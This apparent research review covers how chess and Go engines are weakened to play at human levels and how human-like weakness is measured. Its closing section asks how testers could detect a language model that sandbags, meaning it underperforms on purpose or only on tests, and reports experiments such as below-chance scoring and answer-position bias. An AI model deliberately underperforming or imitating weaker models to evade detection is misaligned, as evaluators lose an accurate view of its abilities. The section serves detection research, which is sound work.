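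Shi and colleagues dealt with the problem by scoring moves in territory. For this they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program that estimates the final margin as well as the win rate. If one move has a selection probability above 90%, their endgame method plays it immediately. Otherwise it discards moves with a selection probability below 1% and moves that cost more than five points of territory compared with the best. Each remaining move has a selection probability $p$ and an expected lead $\delta$, which is negative if the program expects to lose. The method plays the move with the highest value of

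$$s = \begin{cases} p\,/\,\gamma^{-10-\delta} & \text{if } \delta < -10 \\ p & \text{if } -10 \le \delta \le -4 \\ p\,/\,\gamma^{\,4+\delta} & \text{if } \delta > -4 \end{cases}$$

The program therefore aims to lose by 4 to 10 points. Within that range it simply plays the most natural move, and outside it, $\gamma$ determines how heavily it penalises each additional point. Shi and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 2$:

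| Move | Win rate | Expected lead | Selection probability | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E8 | 23.5% | −1.2 points | 47.6% | 0.070 |
| G8 | 51.6% | +0.5 points | 14.1% | 0.006 |
| J8 | 53.8% | +0.6 points | 13.1% | 0.005 |
| F8 | 83.6% | +1.9 points | 10.9% | 0.002 |

E8's win rate is 60 percentage points lower than F8's, but it loses only about three points of territory and is by far the most natural move. Its expected lead is about 2.8 points above the target range, so the method divides 0.476 by $2^{2.8}$, or about 6.8, and gets 0.070, the highest value in the table. The version of Leela Zero with all three changes would have rejected E8 for lowering the win rate too much.

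Starting from ten even endgame positions, that version of Leela Zero won 63 of 100 games against Ray. The territory method won only 37, although it uses KataGo, the stronger program. The territory method's moves were probably also more natural, but the evidence is thin. Measured with KataGo's network, the share of moves with a selection probability below 5% fell from 24% to 9%, but the method uses that same network to choose its moves. Measured with Leela Zero's network, the share hardly changed, from 9.7% to 9.3%. No human reviewed the games.

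The method also needs tuning. On a full-size board with $\gamma = 3$, the program won 29 of 30 games despite being steered towards a close loss. With $\gamma = 5$ it won 17, but the number of improbable moves rose from 66 to 117.

### Strength that depends on the score

A steered program may play like an expert when behind and like a beginner when ahead. Shi and colleagues list this inconsistency as the main drawback of steering. A program with a fixed weakness plays at a steadier level, but its operator must know the opponent's strength in advance, and even well-matched opponents sometimes play one-sided games.

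Fujita (2021), in *AlphaDDA*, tied a program's strength to the score quite directly. AlphaDDA is a version of AlphaZero for the games Connect Four and Othello. Its network gives each position a value between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. One version uses the average value $v$ of its recent positions to set the number of search steps. In Connect Four, the number is

$$N = \left\lceil 10^{\,2(1.4 - v)} \right\rceil$$

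with a maximum of 200. At values up to about 0.25, AlphaDDA searches with all 200 steps. At 0.5 it uses 64 steps, and at 1 only 7. In one game it was certain of winning and so searched only 7 steps. It overlooked that its opponent could complete a line of four on the next move, and lost. A search two turns deep would have found the threat. This is the behaviour that players of weakened chess engines complain about, except that here the score sets off the blunder instead of chance.

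Another version keeps its full search but looks for moves that balance the value. In one Othello game, it had a chance to win a corner, which is valuable because the opponent can never turn over a disc there. It moved next to the corner instead and let the opponent take it. Its average value fell from 0.83 to −0.61 by its next turn, then rose to 0.49 one turn later.

In Othello, the version with the variable search won between 35% and 71% of its games against seven opponents, from full-strength AlphaZero to simple search programs. It won 96% against a random player, because it is much stronger than that even with a single search step. A version that randomly switched off parts of its network had the same problem. The version that balances the value was about even with the random player but lost almost every game to the tree-search programs, because it could not recover from positions it had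 spoiled. Fujita did not test AlphaDDA against people.

Hsueh and Ikeda raise another objection to steering for a 50% win rate. Such a program cancels each of the opponent's mistakes with a bad move of its own, and it plays well whenever the opponent does. The result is then a poor measure of how well the opponent played, so a student learns nothing from winning or losing.

They therefore set a target for how much each move should lose rather than for the state of the game. If the best move would leave the program $a$ points ahead, the target loss is

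$$\ell = \beta\left(1 + \frac{a}{25}\right) \quad \text{for } -25 < a \le 25$$

In a level position, the program looks for a move that loses about $\beta$ points. This target rises to $2\beta$ when the program leads by 25 points or more, and falls to zero when it trails by that much. With a $\beta$ of 3.2, so that the target ranges from zero to 6.4 points, the program won and lost equally often against Pachi, a program of about 3 kyu. Its strength still varies with the score, but gradually, so an opponent who makes a large mistake stays behind for a while.

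To check whether the results reflected the opponent's play, Hsueh and Ikeda calculated how many points Pachi lost per move in each game, then looked for the cut-off that best separated its wins from its losses. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect separation, their method reached 0.70. When Pachi played against itself, the figure was only 0.24, because the other side's blunders decided many of the games. They argued against programs that steer for 50% but did not measure one.

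An observer can also detect successful steering from the final margins alone. In the tests, 57% of the steered games ended with a margin of 10 points or less, compared with 20% when Pachi played itself and only 7% in a small sample of games between people of similar rank. If 20% is the normal figure, each close game multiplies the odds that the program is steering by 2.8, and each game with a larger margin divides them by 1.8. An observer would need about 15 games on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the program was steering.

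### Putting "natural" into a formula

Gentle play and the methods built on it need a measure of how natural a move looks. Leela Zero's selection probabilities are a poor measure because the program never learned from human games. *Playing Good-Quality Games with Weak Players by Combining Programs with Different Roles* (2022), also by Hsueh and Ikeda, splits the task between KataGo, which proposes moves and estimates how much each one loses, and a network trained on human games, which rates how natural each one looks.

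The original formula for combining naturalness and loss sometimes chose unnatural moves. It multiplied a move's naturalness by $0.4^{e}$, where $e$ is the difference in points between the move's loss and the target loss. Hsueh and Ikeda found a position in which the program led by 28 points and had a target loss of 6. The natural move had a probability of 64% and lost nothing, while a less natural one had a probability of 20% and lost 1.5 points. The formula gave the natural move a score of 0.0026 and the other 0.0033, so the program played the less natural move to make a trivial loss. In another position, it rejected a move that had a probability of 95% because the move lost 17 points, and chose a pointless move that had a probability of 0.007% but a loss close to the target.

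Their new formula penalises such differences less severely:

$$s = \frac{p + 0.001}{\left(\dfrac{e^2}{\ell + 1} + 1\right)^{2}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability from the human-trained network. In the first position, the natural move now gets 0.017 and the other 0.013. In the second, the natural move's value is about eight times the other's, so the program gives up 17 points to play the move almost anyone would make.

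Hsueh and Ikeda also changed the search. In one position, the human-trained network gave a natural move a probability of 55%, but KataGo visited it only 3 times in 1,000 because it was 2.6 points worse than the best move. The program discarded moves with fewer than 10 visits, so it could not choose this one. It now starts with the 25 most human-like moves, KataGo's top five moves and the option to pass. It divides half the search equally among these and uses the other half for the four that score best.

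Go experts had rated the naturalness of the earlier version at 3.35 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for human games, 2.90 for Pachi and 1.80 for a program that samples moves by visit count. No experts rated the improved version. It did better on several automatic measures, but most of these use the same human-trained network that helps to choose its moves, so some of the improvement comes from that overlap. The distance between successive moves, a more independent measure, fell from 3.71 to 3.44 grid spaces, almost exactly the human figure of 3.43. But Hsueh and Ikeda still found high-scoring moves that almost no human teacher would play.

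It is also uncertain whether players want a close game. Kuboki, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Factor Analyses on Positive and Negative Evaluations of Games against Go Programs*, studied 6,911 games that 98 players had rated as good or bad on a Japanese Go website. The players won 86.5% of the games. Many apparently mind an easy win more than a heavy defeat. After reducing the influence of the most frequent players, Kuboki and colleagues found that players gave a good rating to 95% of the games they resigned, but only 65% of those the program resigned.

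However, among the 21 players who gave a real mixture of ratings, some preferred close games and others preferred to win by a large margin. One player rated 74% of their easy wins as good, while another of about the same strength rated only 7% of theirs as good. The website asked whether a game was enjoyable or good practice, so the ratings don't separate the two. Its programs were also not necessarily steering the games. But the findings suggest that no single target score would suit everyone.

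The group has since turned to collecting more human judgements. In *囲碁における指導AI 構築のためのアノテーション設計*, Kuboki, Hsueh and Ikeda (2025) designed a scheme for annotating games to build a Go teaching program. Human teachers mark and classify a student's bad moves, choose model moves, and assess the student's play over the whole game. The researchers argue that a good teacher works out a student's weaknesses from such mistakes and adapts the teaching to them. In *Data-Efficient Human-Like Policies at the Group and Individual Levels*, a dissertation that Ikeda supervised, Ogawa (2026) studies how programs can learn humanlike play from limited data.

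## Imitating weaker players

In the Go programs that steer towards a close loss, a network trained on human games is used only to rate how natural each candidate move looks. Such a network can also choose the moves itself. Nobody then has to weaken the program, because it never looks for the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes this as a shift from asking which move a player should make to asking which move a human at a given level will make.

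### Maia

The paper's program, Maia, uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it learned from games between people on Lichess. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each rating group from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Leela can go from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3000 in that many games or fewer.

Training raises the probability that Maia's network assigns to the move the human played. The network also takes the previous 12 turns as input, which adds about 3 percentage points to its accuracy. Maia then plays the most probable move, without any search.

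Each version of Maia best predicted the moves of players rated near the level it was trained on. The 1100 version peaked at 50.8% accuracy, on players rated 1200 to 1299. The 1500 version peaked at 52.2% and the 1900 version at 52.9%. Accuracy fell for players rated above or below each peak, a pattern neither Stockfish nor Leela had shown. Maia's lowest accuracy, 46% for the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, equaled the best Leela network's highest accuracy at any level. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes, which matters most for imitating weak players.

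A score just above 50% is better than it sounds, because players of equal strength often choose different moves. If half the 1100-rated players in some position recapture a pawn, 30% castle and 20% push another pawn, a program that predicts one move can be right at most half the time there.

### One network for every level

The nine versions of Maia were trained separately, so their predictions are inconsistent from one rating to the next. Maia might find the right move at 1300, blunder at 1400 and find it again at 1500, although people improve more steadily. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input, so it can also learn how people change their play against a stronger opponent. In 27% of randomly sampled positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for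 the original Maia.

The gain in accuracy was smaller. Averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2 matched 53.25% of moves and the best single version of Maia matched 51.39%. But a user of the original Maia would pick the version that suits the player. With the 1100, 1500 and 1900 versions assigned to the three groups, Maia averages 52.4%, so Maia-2 leads by less than one percentage point.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* introduces Allie, a model that treats a chess game like a text in which each move is a word. Its developers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 91 million blitz games. Allie predicts a person's next move, how long they would think, and whether they would resign. Its predicted thinking times correlate with the real ones at 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1% of those where the human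 played on. Weakened engines usually don't imitate human thinking times or resignations.

Monroe and colleagues built the current leader, Maia-3, in 2026. Its network treats the board as 64 separate squares and learns how they relate as the position changes, for instance along the lines a rook moves on. The team compared the programs on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Program | Year | Size of network (parameters) | Move-matching accuracy |
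|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 2020 | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 2024 | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 2026 | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 2026 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The general-purpose language model GPT-3.5 scored 53.7% on these positions, more than Maia-2, although OpenAI never built it to play chess.

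Much of the progress since Maia-2 comes from giving models information about the game so far. Maia-2 uses only the current position, while Allie and Maia-3 also use earlier moves. Monroe and colleagues found that including seven earlier positions helped considerably, but including 31 helped no more. Tarun Kumar S reports a score of 55.23% for Otter, which uses both the history and the clock, against 47.61% for a version that uses only the position. Otter's lead over Maia-2 is less certain because the comparison relies on Maia-2's published score.

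### KataGo's human-style network

Go players have had a comparable program since July 2024, when KataGo's developers released a network trained on human games. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes the training data as a large number of games by players of all ranks and periods. Users can choose which rank the network imitates. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum announcement, it can also imitate professional play from any year back to 1800.

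*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa et al., 2025) explains that the network takes the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game as inputs. The date matters because human players changed their openings after AlphaZero. KataGo therefore offers two settings for each amateur rank, one for play before that change and one for play after it. Without this choice, an opponent of the right strength could look odd from the first few moves because its openings came from the wrong period.

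### Searching for moves of the right strength

Maia plays without search, so changing its playing level requires a different network or rating input. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) kept the search but changed what it searches for. They first trained a network, the strength estimator, to estimate a player's strength from each move.

The estimator learns from games sorted by rank. In each training step, it scores seven randomly chosen moves from every rank and averages them, which gives rank $i$ an average score $\beta_i$. Rank 1 is the strongest and rank $n$ the weakest. Training adjusts the network to make the following product as large as possible:

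$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_{i+1}}+\dots+e^{\beta_n}+e^{\beta_\infty}}$$

Under a standard model of contests, each fraction is the probability that rank $i$ beats everyone below it. The last term, $\beta_\infty$, belongs to an extra class weaker than all the human ranks. Chen and colleagues created this class by taking positions from human games and replacing the human's move with a random legal one.

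Suppose there are only two human ranks, with average scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and the random moves average −2.0. The stronger rank has a 60% probability of coming first, and the weaker one has a 92% probability of ranking above the random moves. The product of these probabilities is 0.56, and training raises it by pushing the scores further apart in the right order.

The search then favours moves close to a target score. Ordinary tree search of AlphaZero's type follows, at each step, the move with the highest value of

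$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N_b}}{1+N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the move so far, $P$ is its probability from the policy network, $N$ is its number of visits and $\sum_b N_b$ is the total for all moves. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the policy network gets. Chen and colleagues replace $P$ with

$$P - c_1\hat\delta$$

where $\hat\delta$ measures how far the move's strength score, averaged over the positions the search has examined after it, lies from the target. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and $c_1$ sets the size of the penalty. With a $c_1$ of 0.5, a move with a probability of 40% and a $\hat\delta$ of 0.6 drops to 0.10. A move with a probability of 25% and a $\hat\delta$ of 0.1 drops only to 0.20, so the search now tries it first. The penalty applies equally to moves that are too strong and too weak for the level.

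Chen and colleagues tested the method on human games from 11 ranks in Go and 8 rating groups in chess. They compared it with ordinary tree search and with Wu and colleagues' rule, which discards the least visited moves and samples from the rest by visit count. For the Go comparison, they tuned that rule so each version was about as strong as its counterpart.

| Program | Agreement with human moves, Go | Agreement with human moves, chess |
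|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search, full strength | 50.35% | 46.56% |
| Sampling by visit count | 42.56% | 40.21% |
| Search with estimator, no random class | 52.87% | 38.93% |
| Search with estimator and random class | 51.33% | 47.25% |

In Go, the new search matched almost nine percentage points more of the human moves than random sampling did at equal strength. Among the weakest players, at 3 to 5 kyu, the difference was nearly 12 points. But the unweakened program also matched 50%, probably because its policy network had learned from human games too. So the estimator does little to make the play more human. It lowers the program's strength while keeping the network's existing likeness to human play, much of which random sampling loses.

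Without the random class, the estimator identified players' ranks just as well, but the program using that estimator won at most 6% of its Go games against a mid-level version of the full method. A search constantly tries moves that rarely occur in human games. An estimator trained only on human moves has no basis for scoring these and may rate an absurd move as exactly right for the level.

With the random class, strength fell steadily from setting to setting, but too little. In chess, the strongest setting scored 84.8% against a common opponent and the weakest 17.2%. By the Elo formula, they are about 570 points apart, while the human groups they imitate are about 1,400 points apart, so at least one of the two settings must be far from its target strength. The search formula still contains $Q$, which favours winning moves more and more as visits accumulate, and this may keep the lower settings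 too strong.

### Recognising a player's level from the moves

The estimator can also work out an unknown player's rank by comparing the average score of their moves with the averages for known ranks. It was right more than 80% of the time after 15 games of Go or 26 games of chess. An earlier type of network, which classified the moves directly, was right 49% of the time in Go after 100 games. Chen and colleagues also trained an estimator on only the highest and lowest of the 11 Go ranks, 9 dan and 3–5 kyu. It placed players from all 11 ranks correctly more than 80% of the time, but needed 38 games to do so.

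Kuboki and colleagues improved on this by adding models that imitate human players. For Go, they set KataGo's human-style network to ten different ranks and recorded the probability each version assigned to a player's moves. For chess, they used the nine versions of Maia. Another program then estimated the player's rank from these probabilities, the strength scores and how much the player's moves lost.

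| Number of games | Go, games from many players | Chess, games from many players | Go, games from one player | Chess, games from one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 32.2% | | |
| 5 | 64.8% | 58.7% | 58.1% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| 15 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 63.2% | 60.4% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 86.2% | | |

The headline figures of 80% after 10 games and 92% after 20 come from the first column, where the games belong to different players in the same rating group. Pooling makes the task easier because personal quirks average out and the players' mean rating lies near the middle of the group's range. A single player's rating can be close to the edge. For a player rated 1610, in the 1600–1799 group, an estimate 11 points too low falls in the wrong group. With 15 games from one person, the program chose the right group about 60% of the time and was off by at most one group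 about 97% of the time.

Levels of play therefore differ enough that a dozen or so games usually place a player within one level of the correct one, while a single game is much less reliable. The levels also differ in more than how much the moves lose. Leaving out the losses changed the accuracy in Go by only 0.2 percentage points after 20 games, and in chess by about one point. The strength scores probably contain some of the same information, so the losses are not useless. But a weakened engine can lose the right amount per move and still choose the wrong moves for its level.

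These tests used human games, but a program trained to assign human ranks will also assign one to an engine. The imitators' probabilities are a better check because they show whether a player's moves fit any level. Kuboki and colleagues combine the probabilities into a geometric mean, which falls sharply when a move is very unlikely. Suppose a player makes 20 moves and an imitator gives 19 of them a probability of 40%. If the last is an ordinary blunder with a probability of 10%, the mean is 37%. If it is a senseless move with a probability of one in 10,000, the mean is 26%. A senseless move is improbable at every rank setting, so no assumed rank would explain it.

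The rank labels in such data are imperfect. On Fox, the Go server that supplied the games, new players can start no higher than 3 dan, so many accounts at that rank belong to stronger players. Chen and colleagues' estimator did worse than average at 3 dan, but some of its apparent mistakes may be correct estimates for players whose official rank was too low.

### Why an imitator can be stronger than its models

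Maia's developers noticed that each version plays above the level of the players it learned from. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 version to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, where the others outvote a member who has an occasional lapse.

Suppose a game contains 40 decisions. In 38 of them, 90% of players at a given level find the same sound move, and the other 10% make various mistakes. In each of the other two, 60% make the same mistake. The average player makes 3.8 + 1.2 = 5 mistakes per game, while a program that always plays the most popular move makes only the two common ones.

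*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the 1100 version at about 1600, citing its Lichess account. The program also learned from Lichess games, so both ratings are on the same scale. With a 500-point lead, its expected score against a typical 1100 player is 95%. A 1600 rating would also put the program above the site's average player, who was rated 1525 in 2020.

However, Lichess keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play, and people who choose to play a bot may not be typical opponents. Allie's developers measured a much smaller excess when they put several programs online and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The table shows the rating implied by each program's results against opponents near the two ends of the scale, and the program's average error over all levels.

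| Program | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, moves drawn at random by probability | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie set to 2500, always the most probable move | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie with search matched to human thinking time | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Here the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players is rated about 150 points above them. So the finding that Maia is stronger than the players it imitates is well supported, but the size of the gap depends on the opponents and the type of game.

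The obvious remedy is to draw moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, so that individual lapses occur as often as they do in human play. Allie did this in the second row and came within 34 points of its weakest opponents. Unlike the temperature methods applied to strong engines, this draws from a distribution of human moves. However, it scores lower on move-matching tests. If human players split 50%, 30% and 20% between three moves, a program that always plays the most popular move matches them half the time, while one that reproduces the split matches them only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Move-matching accuracy therefore favours always playing the most likely move, which makes an imitator too strong.

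At high levels, imitation networks instead play worse than the people they imitate. Allie without search performed more than 350 points below its 2500-rated opponents, even though its training games included players of that strength. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the 1900 version of Maia falls short of players rated around 1950 except in the fastest games. Strong players calculate moves ahead, and a network that only recognises patterns cannot fully reproduce the moves they find.

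Jacob and colleagues added a small search of 50 visits, guided by Maia's probabilities, and varied the constant $c$ in the search formula. Raising $c$ keeps the search closer to the human moves Maia predicts and reduces the influence of the search's evaluations.

| Maia version | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
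| 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

With the right setting, search predicted stronger players' moves about a percentage point more accurately and barely changed accuracy for weaker players. Maia's developers had therefore probably seen search reduce accuracy because of how it was tuned. With some settings, the network with search beat the network alone in over 90% of games and still predicted human moves better. Search brought Allie within 30 rating points of its strongest opponents.

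### Believable moves and believable games

An imitator that draws each move separately reproduces how often a group of players makes each mistake, but it plays as if a different member of the group chose each move. It may begin an attack with one move and ignore it with the next, even though both moves are typical of the level. Imitation improves when the network is also given earlier moves, which shows that people's choices are connected over several turns. This history reduces the problem, and so does imitating one person.

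Carlson reports that early attempts to imitate individual players raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games per player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduces Maia4All, which first matches a new player to similar players it has already modeled. According to Carlson, it needs only about 20 games.

Move-matching tests also use positions from human games. A program's own odd moves can lead it to other positions, where the test doesn't measure its play. In Go, Chen and colleagues' search without the random class matched human moves more often than any of their other programs, but it lost nearly every game it played.

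Games against people provide a better test, preferably with the opponent's identity hidden. In *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma et al., 2024), players faced opponents that included Stockfish at its highest level, a downgraded Stockfish 16 and Maia. Every opponent took ten seconds per move, so players couldn't use thinking time to tell them apart. The players thought aloud during the game and said afterwards whether they had faced a human or a machine. They usually recognised full-strength Stockfish as a machine but often took Maia for a human. They were relatively likely to call the downgraded Stockfish's moves "strange".

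This is the most direct evidence that imitation avoids the usual complaint about weakened engines, but the experiment was small. A Chess.com summary, *Can you tell a human opponent from a machine?*, reports 24 participants. The test also left out the opening, because the games began ten moves into an existing game, in positions without forcing tactics.

Allie's opponents knew they were playing a program. Many praised its humanlike mistakes, but several complained about blunders late in the game and about long pauses when only one move made sense. The complaint about late blunders is puzzling, because Allie's move predictions are most accurate near the end of the game. Players may judge blunders more harshly when they know their opponent is a machine, and Allie's developers propose a blind test to check this.

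### Games without records of weak players

Imitation needs many games by players of the right level. Maia was trained on 12 million games for each of its rating groups, the lowest of which began at 1100. Complete beginners leave fewer usable records because they improve too quickly. Chen and colleagues excluded Go players below 5 kyu because their ranks change too often to be reliable labels. Allie's developers found that the supply of human games limited their program more than network size did. Most online games are fast, which also leaves fewer examples of slow play to imitate.

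For a game with no human records, Chen and colleagues suggest using versions of an AlphaZero-type program saved during training as the weaker players. These versions would vary in strength but probably would not play like humans, since early versions of Leela predicted human moves far worse than later ones. Players of a new board game would therefore face the same unnatural opponents that chess players complain about, until enough human games had been recorded.

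### What a low setting leaves in place

Maia-2 uses the same network to play at every level. Jiao and colleagues examined the network's internal state in the positions where they had found that retraining the last layer restored most of the good moves. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 features of the board from that state, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed between the lowest and highest settings. The network therefore still represents threats that Maia-2 ignores when it imitates a beginner.

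When Jiao and colleagues retrained the layer only on internal states from the highest setting and then applied it at the lowest, the share of best moves still rose from 14.4% to 80.0%. In another test, they left the network's weights unchanged and amplified the internal signals linked to the relevant feature. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified signals at random.

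The probes covered only features that a program can read directly from the board, so the results might not hold for long-term plans. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, or that a weak answer from one shows deliberate concealment. The original 1100 version of Maia would be a useful comparison because it imitates the same players but learned only from players of that level, not from stronger ones.

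## Whether the same signs give away a language model that underperforms on purpose

At its lowest settings, Maia-2 plays like a beginner even though its network holds most of what it needs to play better. Similarly, a language model that scored low on purpose would give wrong answers when it could give right ones. When testers see only the answers, as is often the case, their chance of spotting such a model depends on whether its errors look odd, as a weakened engine's blunders do to the people who play against it.

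### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The common ways of weakening an engine have counterparts in a language model. The model could give scattered wrong answers to questions it can answer, like an engine's random blunders. It could cut short its chain of thought, the text in which current models work through a problem before answering, much like limiting an engine's search depth. Or it could give the answers a weaker model would give, as Maia plays the moves weaker players would.

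Some of the signs should also appear in a language model, unless it imitates a weaker model well. Suppose a model can answer all 50 easy questions on a test and 40 of the 50 hard ones. If it spoils a third of its right answers at random, its score drops from 90 to 60, with about 33 easy questions and 27 hard ones right. A model whose real ability is 60 might get 48 easy questions and 12 hard ones right, so missing 17 easy questions instead of two would stand out. A model that cut its reasoning short would fail problems with many steps but still recall facts, much as Stockfish can still evaluate positions when limited to depth 1.

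The comparison with chess engines is limited because a sandbagging model would choose its own errors. Stockfish's operator weakens it with a fixed formula, which anyone can study by giving the engine the same position many times. A sandbagging model could fail only one kind of question, or fail differently on the next test.

A language model might also be able to tell a test from ordinary use and could then underperform only on the test, whereas Stockfish at a given level plays the same way whether or not anyone is rating it. The model's everyday work might then reveal abilities that its test scores don't reflect. This is little help in detecting the dangerous abilities testers care about most, because those seldom come up in ordinary use.

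The most serious difference is that testers have no large record of natural failures. In the earlier example of two players who each blunder once in 20 moves, the observer could tell them apart only by knowing how often a genuine player blunders in easy and in hard positions, and those rates come from millions of human games. For a new language model, testers have no genuinely weaker but otherwise identical model whose mistakes they could collect.

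Human exam results are a poor guide to which questions are hard for a language model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from the US medical licensing exam, an English reading exam and both parts of the SAT, the US college admission test. They treated the models as a class of students and ranked the questions by how hard they were for the class. This ranking agreed only weakly with the human one, with a correlation of 0.13 for medicine and 0.39 for mathematics, where 1 would mean the same order. For 70% of the medical questions that people found hardest, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. A model that fails questions people find easy may therefore not be underperforming on purpose.

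### Answering as a weaker student

If a model could convincingly play a weaker student on request, its errors would do little to show testers that it was underperforming on purpose. So far, simply asking models to do this has not worked. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as a student with a poor grasp of the subject, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical questions. In 35 of the 84 combinations of model and exam, the model scored higher when playing the weak student than it did normally. Examples of real students' mistakes might have helped, but the prompts contained none.

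Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had answered questions about short texts. One half of the pupils got 68.7% right and the other half 66.1%. The models took the same tests, with instructions to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might not always be correct, and scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. OpenAI's and Google's more capable models matched the pupils less closely than those companies' smaller ones did.

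Balog and Bakken also tried the equivalent of random blunders. They changed randomly chosen right answers into wrong ones until the average matched the pupils', but the questions that the simulated pupils failed had almost no relation to those that real pupils failed. Similarly, an engine weakened with random moves loses often enough but makes its mistakes in different places from a human player.

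Limiting the model's memory worked better. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down up to four facts and then answered every question from these notes alone. In another, it saw the question first and could keep only two facts. The table compares the results for two of the models with those for the first half of the pupils.

| Who answered | Difference from the pupils' average score | Correlation with the pupils on which questions are hard |
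|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, told to be a pupil | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, four facts | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, two facts | 23.8 points | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4, told to be a pupil | 28.7 points | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, four facts | 12.9 points | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4, two facts | 27.1 points | 0.40 |

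With four facts, Gemini's average score came close to the pupils', but it still failed largely different questions. Even the best correlation with the pupils' results that either model reached, 0.45, is only slightly higher than the one for random guessing. Guessing probably correlates this well because of the question formats. A guesser is right half the time on true-or-false questions and rarely on questions that require ticking several boxes, which pupils also found hardest.

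This resembles a depth limit in chess, which weakens an engine without giving it a weak player's errors. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that a capable model still picks the facts and reasons well about them. The simulation was about as good when they kept facts at random, so the improvement came from the size of the limit rather than from a childlike choice of what to remember.

A model that is only told to act weak is therefore likely to score too high or fail the wrong questions. But Maia learned to play like a club player from millions of club players' games, and nobody had trained the models in these two studies on students' answers.

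### Scoring worse than a guesser

Scoring worse than chance is a sign of deliberate underperformance that can be detected without a record of natural errors. Psychologists use it to catch people who feign memory loss. On questions with two options, someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right must know the answers in order to avoid them. If Fairy-Stockfish at level −5 uses Stockfish's formula, it would show this sign too, because it would take a free queen less often than if it chose randomly among its candidate moves.

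*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models show it. The study gave three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics). Each model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. One instruction told the model that it was taking an evaluation and should deliberately underperform and act like a much weaker model. Cacioli published the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

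A guesser would get 50 of 500 such questions right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 6.7$$

A score of 30, or 6%, is three standard deviations lower and very unlikely to be bad luck. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject came near it. The lowest score under the instruction to underperform was Llama's 15.6% in law.

The instruction to do badly had little effect on Qwen and Phi. In economics, Qwen scored 54.6% normally and 54.8% with the instruction. Llama's economics score fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. It chose options E and F more often, apparently with little regard to the content, rather than steering away from right answers. It picked E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1% of the time, up from 10.7% and 10.0% normally. On physics questions, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points when the right answer was E and fell by 22.7 points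 when it was A.

Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers. When told to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%. Llama could not do this reliably and never scored below 10.2% under any instruction. Telling the models to answer as a struggling undergraduate again had almost no effect, with accuracy averaged over the 12 combinations differing from normal by less than half a percentage point.

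Cacioli suggests looking for a sudden preference for certain answer positions instead. Counting how often Llama chose each letter would have exposed it, because it had replaced good answers with a crude rule, as an engine does when it plays a random move. This part of the study was exploratory, and the options always appeared in the same order, so some of the preference could come from where the test places its wrong answers. Shuffling the options would settle this by showing whether the model keeps choosing E or avoids the correct answer wherever it appears.

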